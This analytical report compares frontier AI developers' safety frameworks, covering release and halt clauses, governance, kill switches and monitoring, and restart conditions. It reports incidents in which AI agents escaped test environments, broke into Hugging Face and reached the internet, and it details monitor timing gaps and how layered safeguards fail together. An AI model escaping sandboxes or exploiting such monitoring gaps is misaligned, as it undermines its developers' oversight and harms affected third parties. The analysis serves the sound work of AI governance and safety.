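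| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 8 April 2026 | High or critical risk before safeguards | Binding: "only if" mitigated | Binding, if internal use counts as deployment | Binding at critical: "only if" mitigated |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | A capability rated from low to critical | Commitment to halt | Not counted separately | Commitment to halt |
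| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | A critical capability threshold | Commitment to halt | Not counted separately | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Commitment to halt | Not counted separately | None |

"Critical" means different things in different rows, so two companies that both stop at "critical" may stop at quite different levels of capability. Microsoft rates a model critical if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI would rate roughly the same ability High, because it reserves Critical for new kinds of threat and for models that can carry out the whole task themselves.

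### Holding back a release

All six companies commit to holding back a dangerous model until it has safeguards. They differ in what the safeguards must achieve.

Meta will deploy a high-risk or critical model only after it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". A model at that level could not contribute substantially to any of the routes to catastrophe that Meta has described.

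Google DeepMind's framework sets out a procedure for releasing models but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. A model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. At a critical capability level, the reviewers must also have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the deployment is acceptably safe. They can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google DeepMind wants mitigations in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It also allows a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, to skip the full capability assessment if the reviewers accept the risk.

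The excerpts in METR's survey are less specific. Amazon commits firmly that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold, but "appropriate" is undefined. Microsoft uses its ratings to inform decisions about mitigations and deployment. METR credits xAI with a commitment to halt deployment, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures.

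OpenAI's 2025 standard requires safeguards for a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". He thought the new version was better than the old one but "underspecified".

OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a required score for each safeguard, but it does so case by case, so its framework sets no general level of assurance. Its long list of possible safeguards is "illustrative", and OpenAI warns readers not to treat it as a checklist. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of them lets 1,000 through, and one that blocks 99.99 per cent lets 10 through. OpenAI could call either filter sufficient without contradicting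 its framework.

The framework does contain duties that someone could check. Before a release, OpenAI's staff must write a Safeguards Report. It should list each way the model could cause severe harm, match safeguards to it, give evidence of how well they work, assess the residual risk and note any gaps in the information. For High models, OpenAI also "will require" a set of security practices, including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. When OpenAI published the framework, it claimed "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient, and these duties partly support that claim.

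But nearly all of these duties require a company to take certain steps, not to reach a result. OpenAI would plainly break its rule if it released a High model without a report, but nobody could point to a rule it had broken if it wrote a thorough report and then accepted weak safeguards. Stein-Perlman is therefore right about the standard for release, and the same objection applies to Google DeepMind's "acceptable" risk. Meta is a little more open to criticism because it describes the level its safeguards must reach, although Meta itself judges whether they reach it.

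### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

OpenAI's earlier rule, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was simpler. The company rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards, called the post-mitigation score, was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. If the score was critical, development had to stop until better safeguards lowered it.

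The score was hard to measure. OpenAI re-ran its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it called "flawed" when it abandoned the method in 2025. A model trained to refuse requests for hacking help will score low on a hacking test, but a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) can still use its full hacking ability. Other safeguards have no effect on the score even when they work. For example, monitoring accounts for suspicious use and banning the culprits does not change how well the model does on the test.

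Under version 2, OpenAI therefore rates what a model can do without safeguards and then judges the safeguards separately. This is a better way to assess risk, but it changes what a rating means. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could not sell a model with a post-mitigation score of high or critical. Under version 2, a model keeps its Critical rating however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI can still sell it, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber.

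OpenAI tells its staff to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The halt lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. This is a stop clause because it has a trigger, an activity that must halt and a condition for restarting.

The restart condition is weak, however, because it requires controls to be "specified", not installed. In April 2025 OpenAI had published a list of required security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, so it would have had to halt development of the first model to reach Critical. Once OpenAI writes the missing standard, the instruction would not halt the next Critical model in the same area. If OpenAI writes it before any model reaches Critical, the instruction will never halt anything. That may well have been the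 purpose, since the threat of a halt gives the company a reason to prepare early.

Another provision partly closes this gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Together, the two provisions mean that OpenAI must first stop until a Critical standard exists and may then train the model only under adequate safeguards, so writing the standard is not enough for training to resume. But the safeguards condition, which is the more important one, depends on the same vague phrase that Stein-Perlman criticised. An outsider could most easily check whether a written standard exists, but that is also the easiest condition for the company to meet.

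"Further development" is undefined too. Imagine that a model reaches Critical halfway through an RL run. OpenAI would clearly have to stop the run. It is less clear whether its researchers could still:

- test the model to find out how dangerous it is
- train it to refuse harmful requests
- use it to write code for other projects
- train a smaller model on its answers
- begin pretraining its successor.

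A sensible rule would allow the tests and probably the refusal training, which makes the model safer. It would forbid some of the others, such as using a model with Critical hacking ability for everyday programming with full access to the company's network. OpenAI's framework leaves all five to judgement and leans towards a narrow reading. It says the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff that reviews the evidence, "will strive" to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The framework lists three options for the group when it reviews safeguards, and halting a training run is not among them. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions.

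The instruction may also not be binding, since OpenAI placed it in a column of "guidelines". OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower stop some weeks before the rating, when OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

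### The second OpenAI document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. Its Tier 3 definitions for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical abilities match the Preparedness Framework's definitions of Critical almost word for word.

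OpenAI attaches no action to Tier 3 and relies on a general rule about residual risk. If the risk is above acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed" unless further measures reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The rule doesn't cover a model still in training whose risk is unacceptable, which is the case a stop rule exists for. A reader could infer that OpenAI would refuse to approve more training, but OpenAI doesn't promise to halt it.

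The omission is odd because the newer document covers smaller disasters. Under it, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight.

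OpenAI (2026) said on publication day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. The promise to halt training appears to be one of those practices. A regulator who read only the Frontier Governance Framework would find a release gate but no stop rule for development.

OpenAI's later statements come closer to a rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would cover every frontier run, not just those with a Critical model, and would put the burden on whoever wants to continue. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on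 a framework to turn the practice into rules. By November it had made part of the practice a requirement. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

### Continued training at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind requires a hold on release but treats a hold on training only as a possibility. Version 3.1 of its framework makes further training depend on how well the company protects the model's weights. If a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, the company must show that its safeguards against misuse are adequate, but "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". At the levels for AI research, where a model greatly speeds up AI development or could replace whole research teams, this requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not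 training.

For security, Google DeepMind recommends a level for each ability on a scale from RAND, a research institute:

| Critical ability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | 3 |
| Full automation of any team working on AI capabilities | 4 |

Level 2+ is meant to deal with insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Level 4 would add measures such as isolating the weights and hardening the data centres. If a model's protection falls short, its risk is not acceptable for further development. This implies that training should pause, although Google DeepMind's rules on accepting risk contain no explicit instruction to halt. But Google DeepMind can "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches the protection that similar models have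 elsewhere. Training would therefore stop only if security was below the recommended level and Google DeepMind also declined to accept it.

METR counted the previous version, 3.0, among the policies with conditions for halting development, and version 3.1 might still qualify because of its security condition. Under that condition, however, Google DeepMind could continue to train a model of any ability without having shown that its other safeguards work, as long as its security was strong enough.

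Meta used blunter language in 2025. Its framework had three bands, each with an instruction: release a moderate-risk model, do not release a high-risk one, and stop development of a critical one. In the passage METR quotes, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". In the 2026 framework, Meta removed those words from the sentence and promised only to take the measures in its table, where the critical band is now labeled "Develop with Mitigations".

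The conditions under this label are still strict, although the label itself suggests that Meta gave up its stop rule. Meta will continue developing a critical model "only" if its risk assessments are complete and it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Until then, development must stop. This is stricter than OpenAI's halt clause, which ends when OpenAI has specified its safeguards.

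Meta also widened the trigger. In 2025 it applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so a model that gave the same help as a rival's might never have counted. It now applies if continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

Meta's framework is loosely drafted in places. Its table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text below the table gives a more exact target. Meta promises protections to prevent the theft of a model's weights at the high band, but at the critical band, where theft would do more damage, it promises them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The critical band also covers a model whose release would uniquely enable a catastrophe in a way that Meta cannot mitigate. Meta says development should stop in that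 case because keeping the model safe would mean restricting access to so few people that ordinary development could not continue.

### What a release gate leaves uncovered

A model held back by a release gate is still on the company's servers, where its weights can be stolen. A thief can run the model without the monitoring and account checks the company was preparing, and can train it further to remove its refusals. A longer delay may increase this danger because it gives thieves more time to steal a model the company already knows is dangerous.

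Release gates also don't cover the company's own use of a model. An AI agent that writes code for its developer may hold passwords, run programs on thousands of machines and help to train its successor. Free Press Journal reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A release gate could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the model.

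The frameworks deal with theft more fully than with internal use. OpenAI requires its High security controls in all three areas as soon as a model reaches High, without waiting for a release. Its rules for internal use depend on the area:

- In cybersecurity, a High model needs safeguards against misalignment, which here means acting against the developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment".
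- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's guidelines require safeguards against misuse only before release to outsiders.
- In AI self-improvement, they require only security controls.

OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently because a model with hacking skills might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. That is sensible, but the result is strange, because a model rated High in self-improvement needs no safeguards for internal use even though it does its most consequential work inside the company, as an assistant to OpenAI's researchers. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model as a potential response, which would help if OpenAI adopted it. The framework also gives no number for "large-scale", so OpenAI and its critics could disagree about whether 50 copies or 5,000 are enough to need safeguards.

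Google DeepMind concluded that background checks and access restrictions were enough to address misuse by its own employees, but it is more cautious about the models themselves. A model reaches a threshold in version 3.1 of its framework when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its surroundings, that the company cannot rule out that it will seriously undermine human control. The company will then assess the risk periodically and add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if internal use would otherwise be too risky.

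Meta's list of planned deployments ranges from internal deployment to open release. If "deployment" has the same meaning in the table of risk bands, Meta must mitigate the risk of a high-risk model before letting its own staff use it. On this reading, Meta has the broadest gate of the companies compared here. It also promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly.

### Why promises to halt development are rarer

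Of the twelve policies METR reviewed, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. The difference is clearer among the six companies in the table. All six have conditions for halting deployment, but Amazon and xAI have none for halting development. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which covered development as well as deployment, but by METR's count their own policies include only the promise about deployment.

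Part of the explanation is commercial. Delaying a release postpones income, but the company can keep improving the model in the meantime. Halting training stops that improvement and lets rivals catch up. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause had hurt it competitively.

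It is also easier to attach a rule to a release, because a release has a date and someone has to approve it. Google DeepMind carries out its full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, and OpenAI also runs its standard tests before deployment. Training has fewer natural decision points, because a model improves gradually over weeks. A company that wants to stop training at a threshold has to choose checkpoints, test a model that is still changing, and decide what to do if training has continued by the time the results arrive.

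The hardest problem is that a developer often needs more training to make a model safe. Google DeepMind's list of mitigations includes safety training after the main training run and training to align the model with its developer's intentions. A rule that forbade all development would also forbid these. A good stop clause has to distinguish training that adds dangerous ability from training that reduces risk, even though one run can do both. OpenAI's "halt further development" doesn't make this distinction. Meta partly avoids the problem by allowing development to continue under validated safeguards, but it still has to obtain those safeguards while development is stopped.

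Some of these difficulties would be smaller if every developer had the same duty. In the November proposal, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. This condition would apply to development as well as release. They argued that common standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind. However, this is a proposal to the industry and is not part of OpenAI's framework.

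## Who can order a stop and how it is carried out

A company can halt an AI activity in two ways. Executives and directors can order a halt after reviewing a model's test results and safeguards. Staff on duty can also stop a single job within minutes or hours when a monitoring system reports that a model may be breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI has described both in some detail.

### From OpenAI's advisers to its board

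Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but it cannot order a stop itself. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The 2023 version stated that leadership could decide without the group, so the group could not block a release by withholding its advice.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. On paper, directors could also order a release that he wanted to hold back. The board's Safety and Security Committee can only delay releases. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and so helped to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI appointed an independent chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave the committee authority to delay a release until the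 company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The committee can use this power only if it hears of a problem in time. OpenAI said in November 2026 that the findings of the staff's safety reviews between stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open which cases the group sees. There is also a dispute about who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

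The committee's stated power to delay covers releases, so to halt a training run against the chief executive's wishes, directors would have to rely on the board's general power to reverse his decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to slow or stop development or deployment of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "whenever we find" that the safety risk of proceeding is unacceptable. "We" could mean the staff, the chief executive or the board.

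A board may also find its formal powers hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, for reasons other than a stop rule. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. A board that overruled a popular chief executive on a release could face the same pressure.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, gave the decision to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company follows the policy. They received a report on a model's abilities, determined whether the model had stayed below the threshold, and settled any questions about deployment. The policy didn't explain what would happen if they disagreed. If both had to approve, the officer had a veto that nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has.

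If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's agreement. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. The Trust can't halt a training run, but it can choose directors who would replace a reckless chief executive. That remedy is slow, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

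The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework assigned such decisions to an "appropriate governance function" and gave three examples: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. One or more of them would approve the company's response when a model reached an early-warning threshold. The framework did not rank the councils or specify whether an executive could overrule them.

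| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board; its safety committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff, through a written report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers; the Trust only by changing the directors |
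| Google DeepMind, February 2025 framework | Staff, through a response plan | One or more of three councils | Not stated |

### When the person who wants to ship also decides

A chief executive answers for the company's revenue and competitive position, so he has more reason than a safety panel to release a model. OpenAI's chief executive can release one against the panel's advice unless the board or its committee intervenes. Anthropic's requirement for a second signature helps only if the second person has different incentives. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also a co-founder and its chief science officer. His scientific knowledge equipped him to judge the evidence, but he also had a stake in the models' success. A clinical hold avoids this conflict because the FDA, not the sponsor, decides when it ends.

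One remedy is to let any of several people block a release. Suppose a reviewer deciding alone would let through 30 per cent of dangerous models and block 10 per cent of safe ones. If any of three such reviewers can block a release, and they make their mistakes independently, only 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of dangerous models get through, but the company also holds back 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of safe ones.

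Three vetoes reduce the average loss from $0.73 billion to $0.30 billion, using the figures from the earlier worked decision (a 20 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold, $10 billion of average harm if it is, and $0.6 billion for a delay). This reduction depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Three executives who read the same report and own shares in the same company will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes always coincide, the extra vetoes do not reduce the loss at all.

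### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

An AI agent can do damage long before a board has time to meet. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI described a faster procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

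If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the activity to continue. OpenAI's rule works like a rule-out trigger, but applies to a single job instead of a whole model. Suppose the teams receive 100 such alarms in a year, of which 10 are real breaches. Within half an hour they can prove that 60 of the alarms are false and 4 are real, leaving 36 unresolved. Under OpenAI's rule they pause the 40 activities not proven safe, including all 10 breaches. If they could pause only after proving a breach, they would pause 4 and let the other 6 breaches continue while they investigated. OpenAI's rule thus stops 6 more breaches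 but causes 30 needless pauses. That is worthwhile if a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing and a breach could spread to other companies' systems.

The activity continues while the teams investigate, which weakens the protection. OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity, so nearly an hour could pass before a pause even if staff meet both time limits.

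The wording also gives staff some discretion. OpenAI wrote only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an immediate halt after 30 minutes. OpenAI also did not explain who decides if the three teams disagree. The research team might be more willing to accept that an alarm is false, since a pause interrupts research. The word "conclusively" should favour any team that still takes the alarm seriously, because an alarm is hard to call conclusively false while one team disagrees.

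OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a different arrangement for the company's own staff when they use a long-running model. The monitor can pause a session immediately and alert the user, who may continue the work after deciding that the alarm was false. This stops the work sooner than the August rule does, but it lets the user whose work was interrupted decide whether to resume. A stricter design would pause the session immediately and have someone else make that decision.

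OpenAI has been moving towards automatic stops. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 2 September the company told 31 members of Congress it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. By November it had an automatic stop for one kind of event. During the research stage, work halts if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This trigger suits automation because OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection, so any contact is a sign that something has gone wrong. A yes-or-no test for whether a model is trying to deceive its developers would be much harder to build.

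### What monitoring costs

OpenAI said that this monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored models use for inference (running a model to produce output, rather than training it). It added that the figure varies substantially between workloads.

eWeek equates this with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is probably too high. Training also uses computing power to update the weights, and some inference may not be monitored. If monitored inference took up 40 per cent of a cluster's capacity, the monitors would need another 8 per cent. The real share is unknown, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

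The cost of monitoring matters because an unmonitored job raises no alarm for staff to act on. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and left out some other training and inference in which models used tools. In August it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. By late October the company was also monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A company could save money by monitoring less without changing its stop rule, but it would then stop fewer activities.

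OpenAI limits the cost by using its monitors in layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, all before humans respond. When OpenAI ran the system on a simulation of the July break-in, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after first escaping, so even an hour's delay would have left time to stop them. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and a faster attack would leave less time.

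### Control Room

After someone decides to stop a job, the company still has to find it and shut it down. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a kill switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the switch as a central system for tracking every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

Each job first gets an identity number from Control Room. The number also links an agent's job to its approved safety case. The job attaches its number to every request to an inference engine, the system that runs the model, and the engine checks for Control Room's permission before it produces any output. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by having Control Room mark its number as stopped. The engines then refuse the job's requests. The job's own code can keep running, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch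 For Rogue Models* (2026) explains, but it gets no more output from the model.

OpenAI put the control in the engines because researchers write their job code in many different ways and often change it. According to Raj, the engines have fewer and more uniform paths, so one check can cover them all. A stop also doesn't depend on each researcher having written a shutdown command correctly. If a job uses several models, the same number stops its output from all of them.

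Output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that lets the system handle a very large number of requests. OpenAI said it is "working to drive this number down to zero", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

But the 35 seconds do not include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* emphasises. Under the August procedure, those steps could take nearly an hour. Eliminating the last 35 seconds would therefore matter little unless a monitoring system could order the stop without waiting for staff. According to the Russian-language news site The Insider, this is possible during frontier training, when a second model monitors the one being trained and can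 instruct Control Room to stop the job.

If Control Room fails, every request to a model is blocked until the service is working again. Engineers call this design fail-closed. A fail-open system would let jobs continue unsupervised during a fault. However, with a fail-closed system, one broken service can halt all the research that depends on it. When The Insider reported on the launch, this mode already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

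Control Room covers only research. The servers that provide models to customers are more centralised, and OpenAI already had separate systems for taking those models down. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

Other companies are also building kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls them a possible last line of defence, but adds that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch that reliably stops today's research jobs is useful, but it might not stop such a system.

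### The difference between a switch and a rule

A stop rule is needed to determine when work may restart after a kill switch ends a running job. Suppose a monitor stops a training job at two in the morning because the model may have obtained a password it should not have. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. At nine, the researcher who owns the job reports finding a configuration error and asks to run the same experiment again.

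Control Room will keep the old job stopped, but it can't determine whether her explanation justifies a new one. That requires a rule on who may approve the new run, what evidence she must provide, and whether other jobs with the same error must stop in the meantime. Without such a rule, filling in a form may be enough to end the stop. The safety-case requirement partly meets this need for jobs in which a model acts as an agent, if the approver considers what happened overnight.

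If a board ordered all training of a dangerous model to stop, engineers could spend days tracing jobs that different teams had started with different code. A central register of jobs makes such an order much easier to carry out and check. It also makes a short pause less disruptive, since staff can stop one suspicious job without shutting down a whole cluster. People may then be more willing to order a pause.

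The August 30-minute rule sets a trigger and specifies which teams must act, which the switch alone does not do. Staff must prove that an alarm is false to avoid a pause, but OpenAI's August description gives no condition for restarting the job, so they might be able to resume with weaker evidence. A team that fails to clear an alarm at minute 30 could then pause the job and restart it at minute 40 with the alarm still unexplained.

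## What must be shown before work resumes

A halted activity is safer to restart only if something has changed since the halt, which is not the case when a team fails to clear an alarm and restarts the job ten minutes later. A good restart condition prevents this by specifying how much risk may remain and what evidence the company needs to restart. Frontier frameworks tend to be vague about both. METR summarises the usual commitment as halting development if worrying abilities emerge before "the appropriate mitigations" are in place, which leaves each company to decide what is appropriate.

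### Which risk each treatment lowers

A dangerous model can do harm if someone steals it, if an authorized user misuses it, or if it acts against its developer's intentions. No treatment deals with all three. In the table, "classifier" means a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

| Treatment | Risk it mainly lowers | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights, such as strict access limits and encryption | Theft | Misuse by customers |
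| Refusals and classifiers | Misuse by customers | A thief, who can train away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers |
| Restricted access, such as identity checks and vetted customers | Misuse by strangers | A model that misbehaves while doing honest work |
| Isolation and monitoring | Harmful actions by the model itself; monitoring also catches misuse | Theft of the weights |
| Alignment training | The model's tendency to attempt harmful actions | A thief, who can retrain the model |

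The fix has to address the finding that caused the stop. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI limited what a misbehaving model could reach by moving code written by its models into stronger sandboxes, adding barriers between risky jobs and the internet, and removing shared services that an agent might exploit. It also changed the training so that the scoring system would better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, which should make misbehaviour less frequent. Better refusals for customers would not have addressed the breakout.

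Each treatment also needs its own test. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI suggests measuring refusals by how much effort expert attackers need to bypass them. For identity checks, testers would count how many accounts they could open undetected. For monitoring of agents, they could train a hostile agent and count how often the monitors catch it. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to break through weaker copies of the real security controls. The company has some margin as long as the model fails, and a success warns the company before the real controls are breached.

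### Who decides that the risk is low enough

To judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the model's ability, the ways it could cause harm, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already create. If the group is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, it can recommend deployment.

OpenAI doesn't say how confident the group must be. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI will have outsiders attack the safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and good testers are available. The safeguards have to address only "plausible known" routes to severe harm, so unidentified routes can't block a release.

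A company could state its confidence in numbers. For example, it could promise to resume work only when it was 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would succeed. It would then need to run about 3,000 independent test attacks with no successes, or about 4,700 with one success. These figures hold only if the test attacks resemble real ones, and real attackers look for weaknesses the testers missed. A numerical standard would still let an outsider check whether the company had done enough testing, which a promise to be "confident" would not.

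OpenAI restarted a long-running model in 2026 on much less evidence. It had paused access after the model failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI considered the missed ones low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had started a second session of Codex to reach a command-line tool.

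Replaying past failures is a sensible minimum test, since a safeguard that can't stop a known failure is unlikely to stop a new one. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, which made the test easier to pass. The set of failures was also small, so it supports only a weak claim, however well the monitor does on it. OpenAI restored only limited access afterwards, which is appropriate given the limited evidence.

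Live events are better evidence than replays. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in suggested that its newer monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. In September 2026, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this newer monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one case, but OpenAI could not have tuned the system to it beforehand.

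### When two safeguards fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the residual risk then depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. Imagine a model that refuses 90 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a classifier that blocks 90 per cent of such attempts when tested alone. The share that gets past both is

share that beats the refusals × share *of those* that also beats the classifier.

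Suppose the refusals and the classifier each miss one in ten attempts. If their failures are independent, the classifier also misses one in ten of the attempts that get past the refusals, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent get through. If both fail on exactly the same attempts, the classifier catches nothing that the refusals missed, and 10 per cent get through.

| Relation between the failures | Share of attempts past the refusals that the classifier misses | Share past both | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
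|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Partly shared | 50% | 5% | 500 |
| Identical | 100% | 10% | 1,000 |

Safeguards are likely to fail together when they share a weakness. If an attacker hides a request in a code that neither the model nor the classifier recognises as dangerous, both may let it pass. An identity check complements the model's refusals better than the classifier does, because a clever prompt doesn't help anyone get through it. A company that reports 90 per cent effectiveness for each of two safeguards has therefore not given enough information to work out the residual risk. It also has to collect attacks that beat one safeguard and try them on the other.

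An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. At a 1 per cent success rate, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5 per cent, although each attempt is no harder. If the other safeguards fail together and the success rate rises to 10 per cent, five attempts give the attacker a 41 per cent chance, so the ban protects much less.

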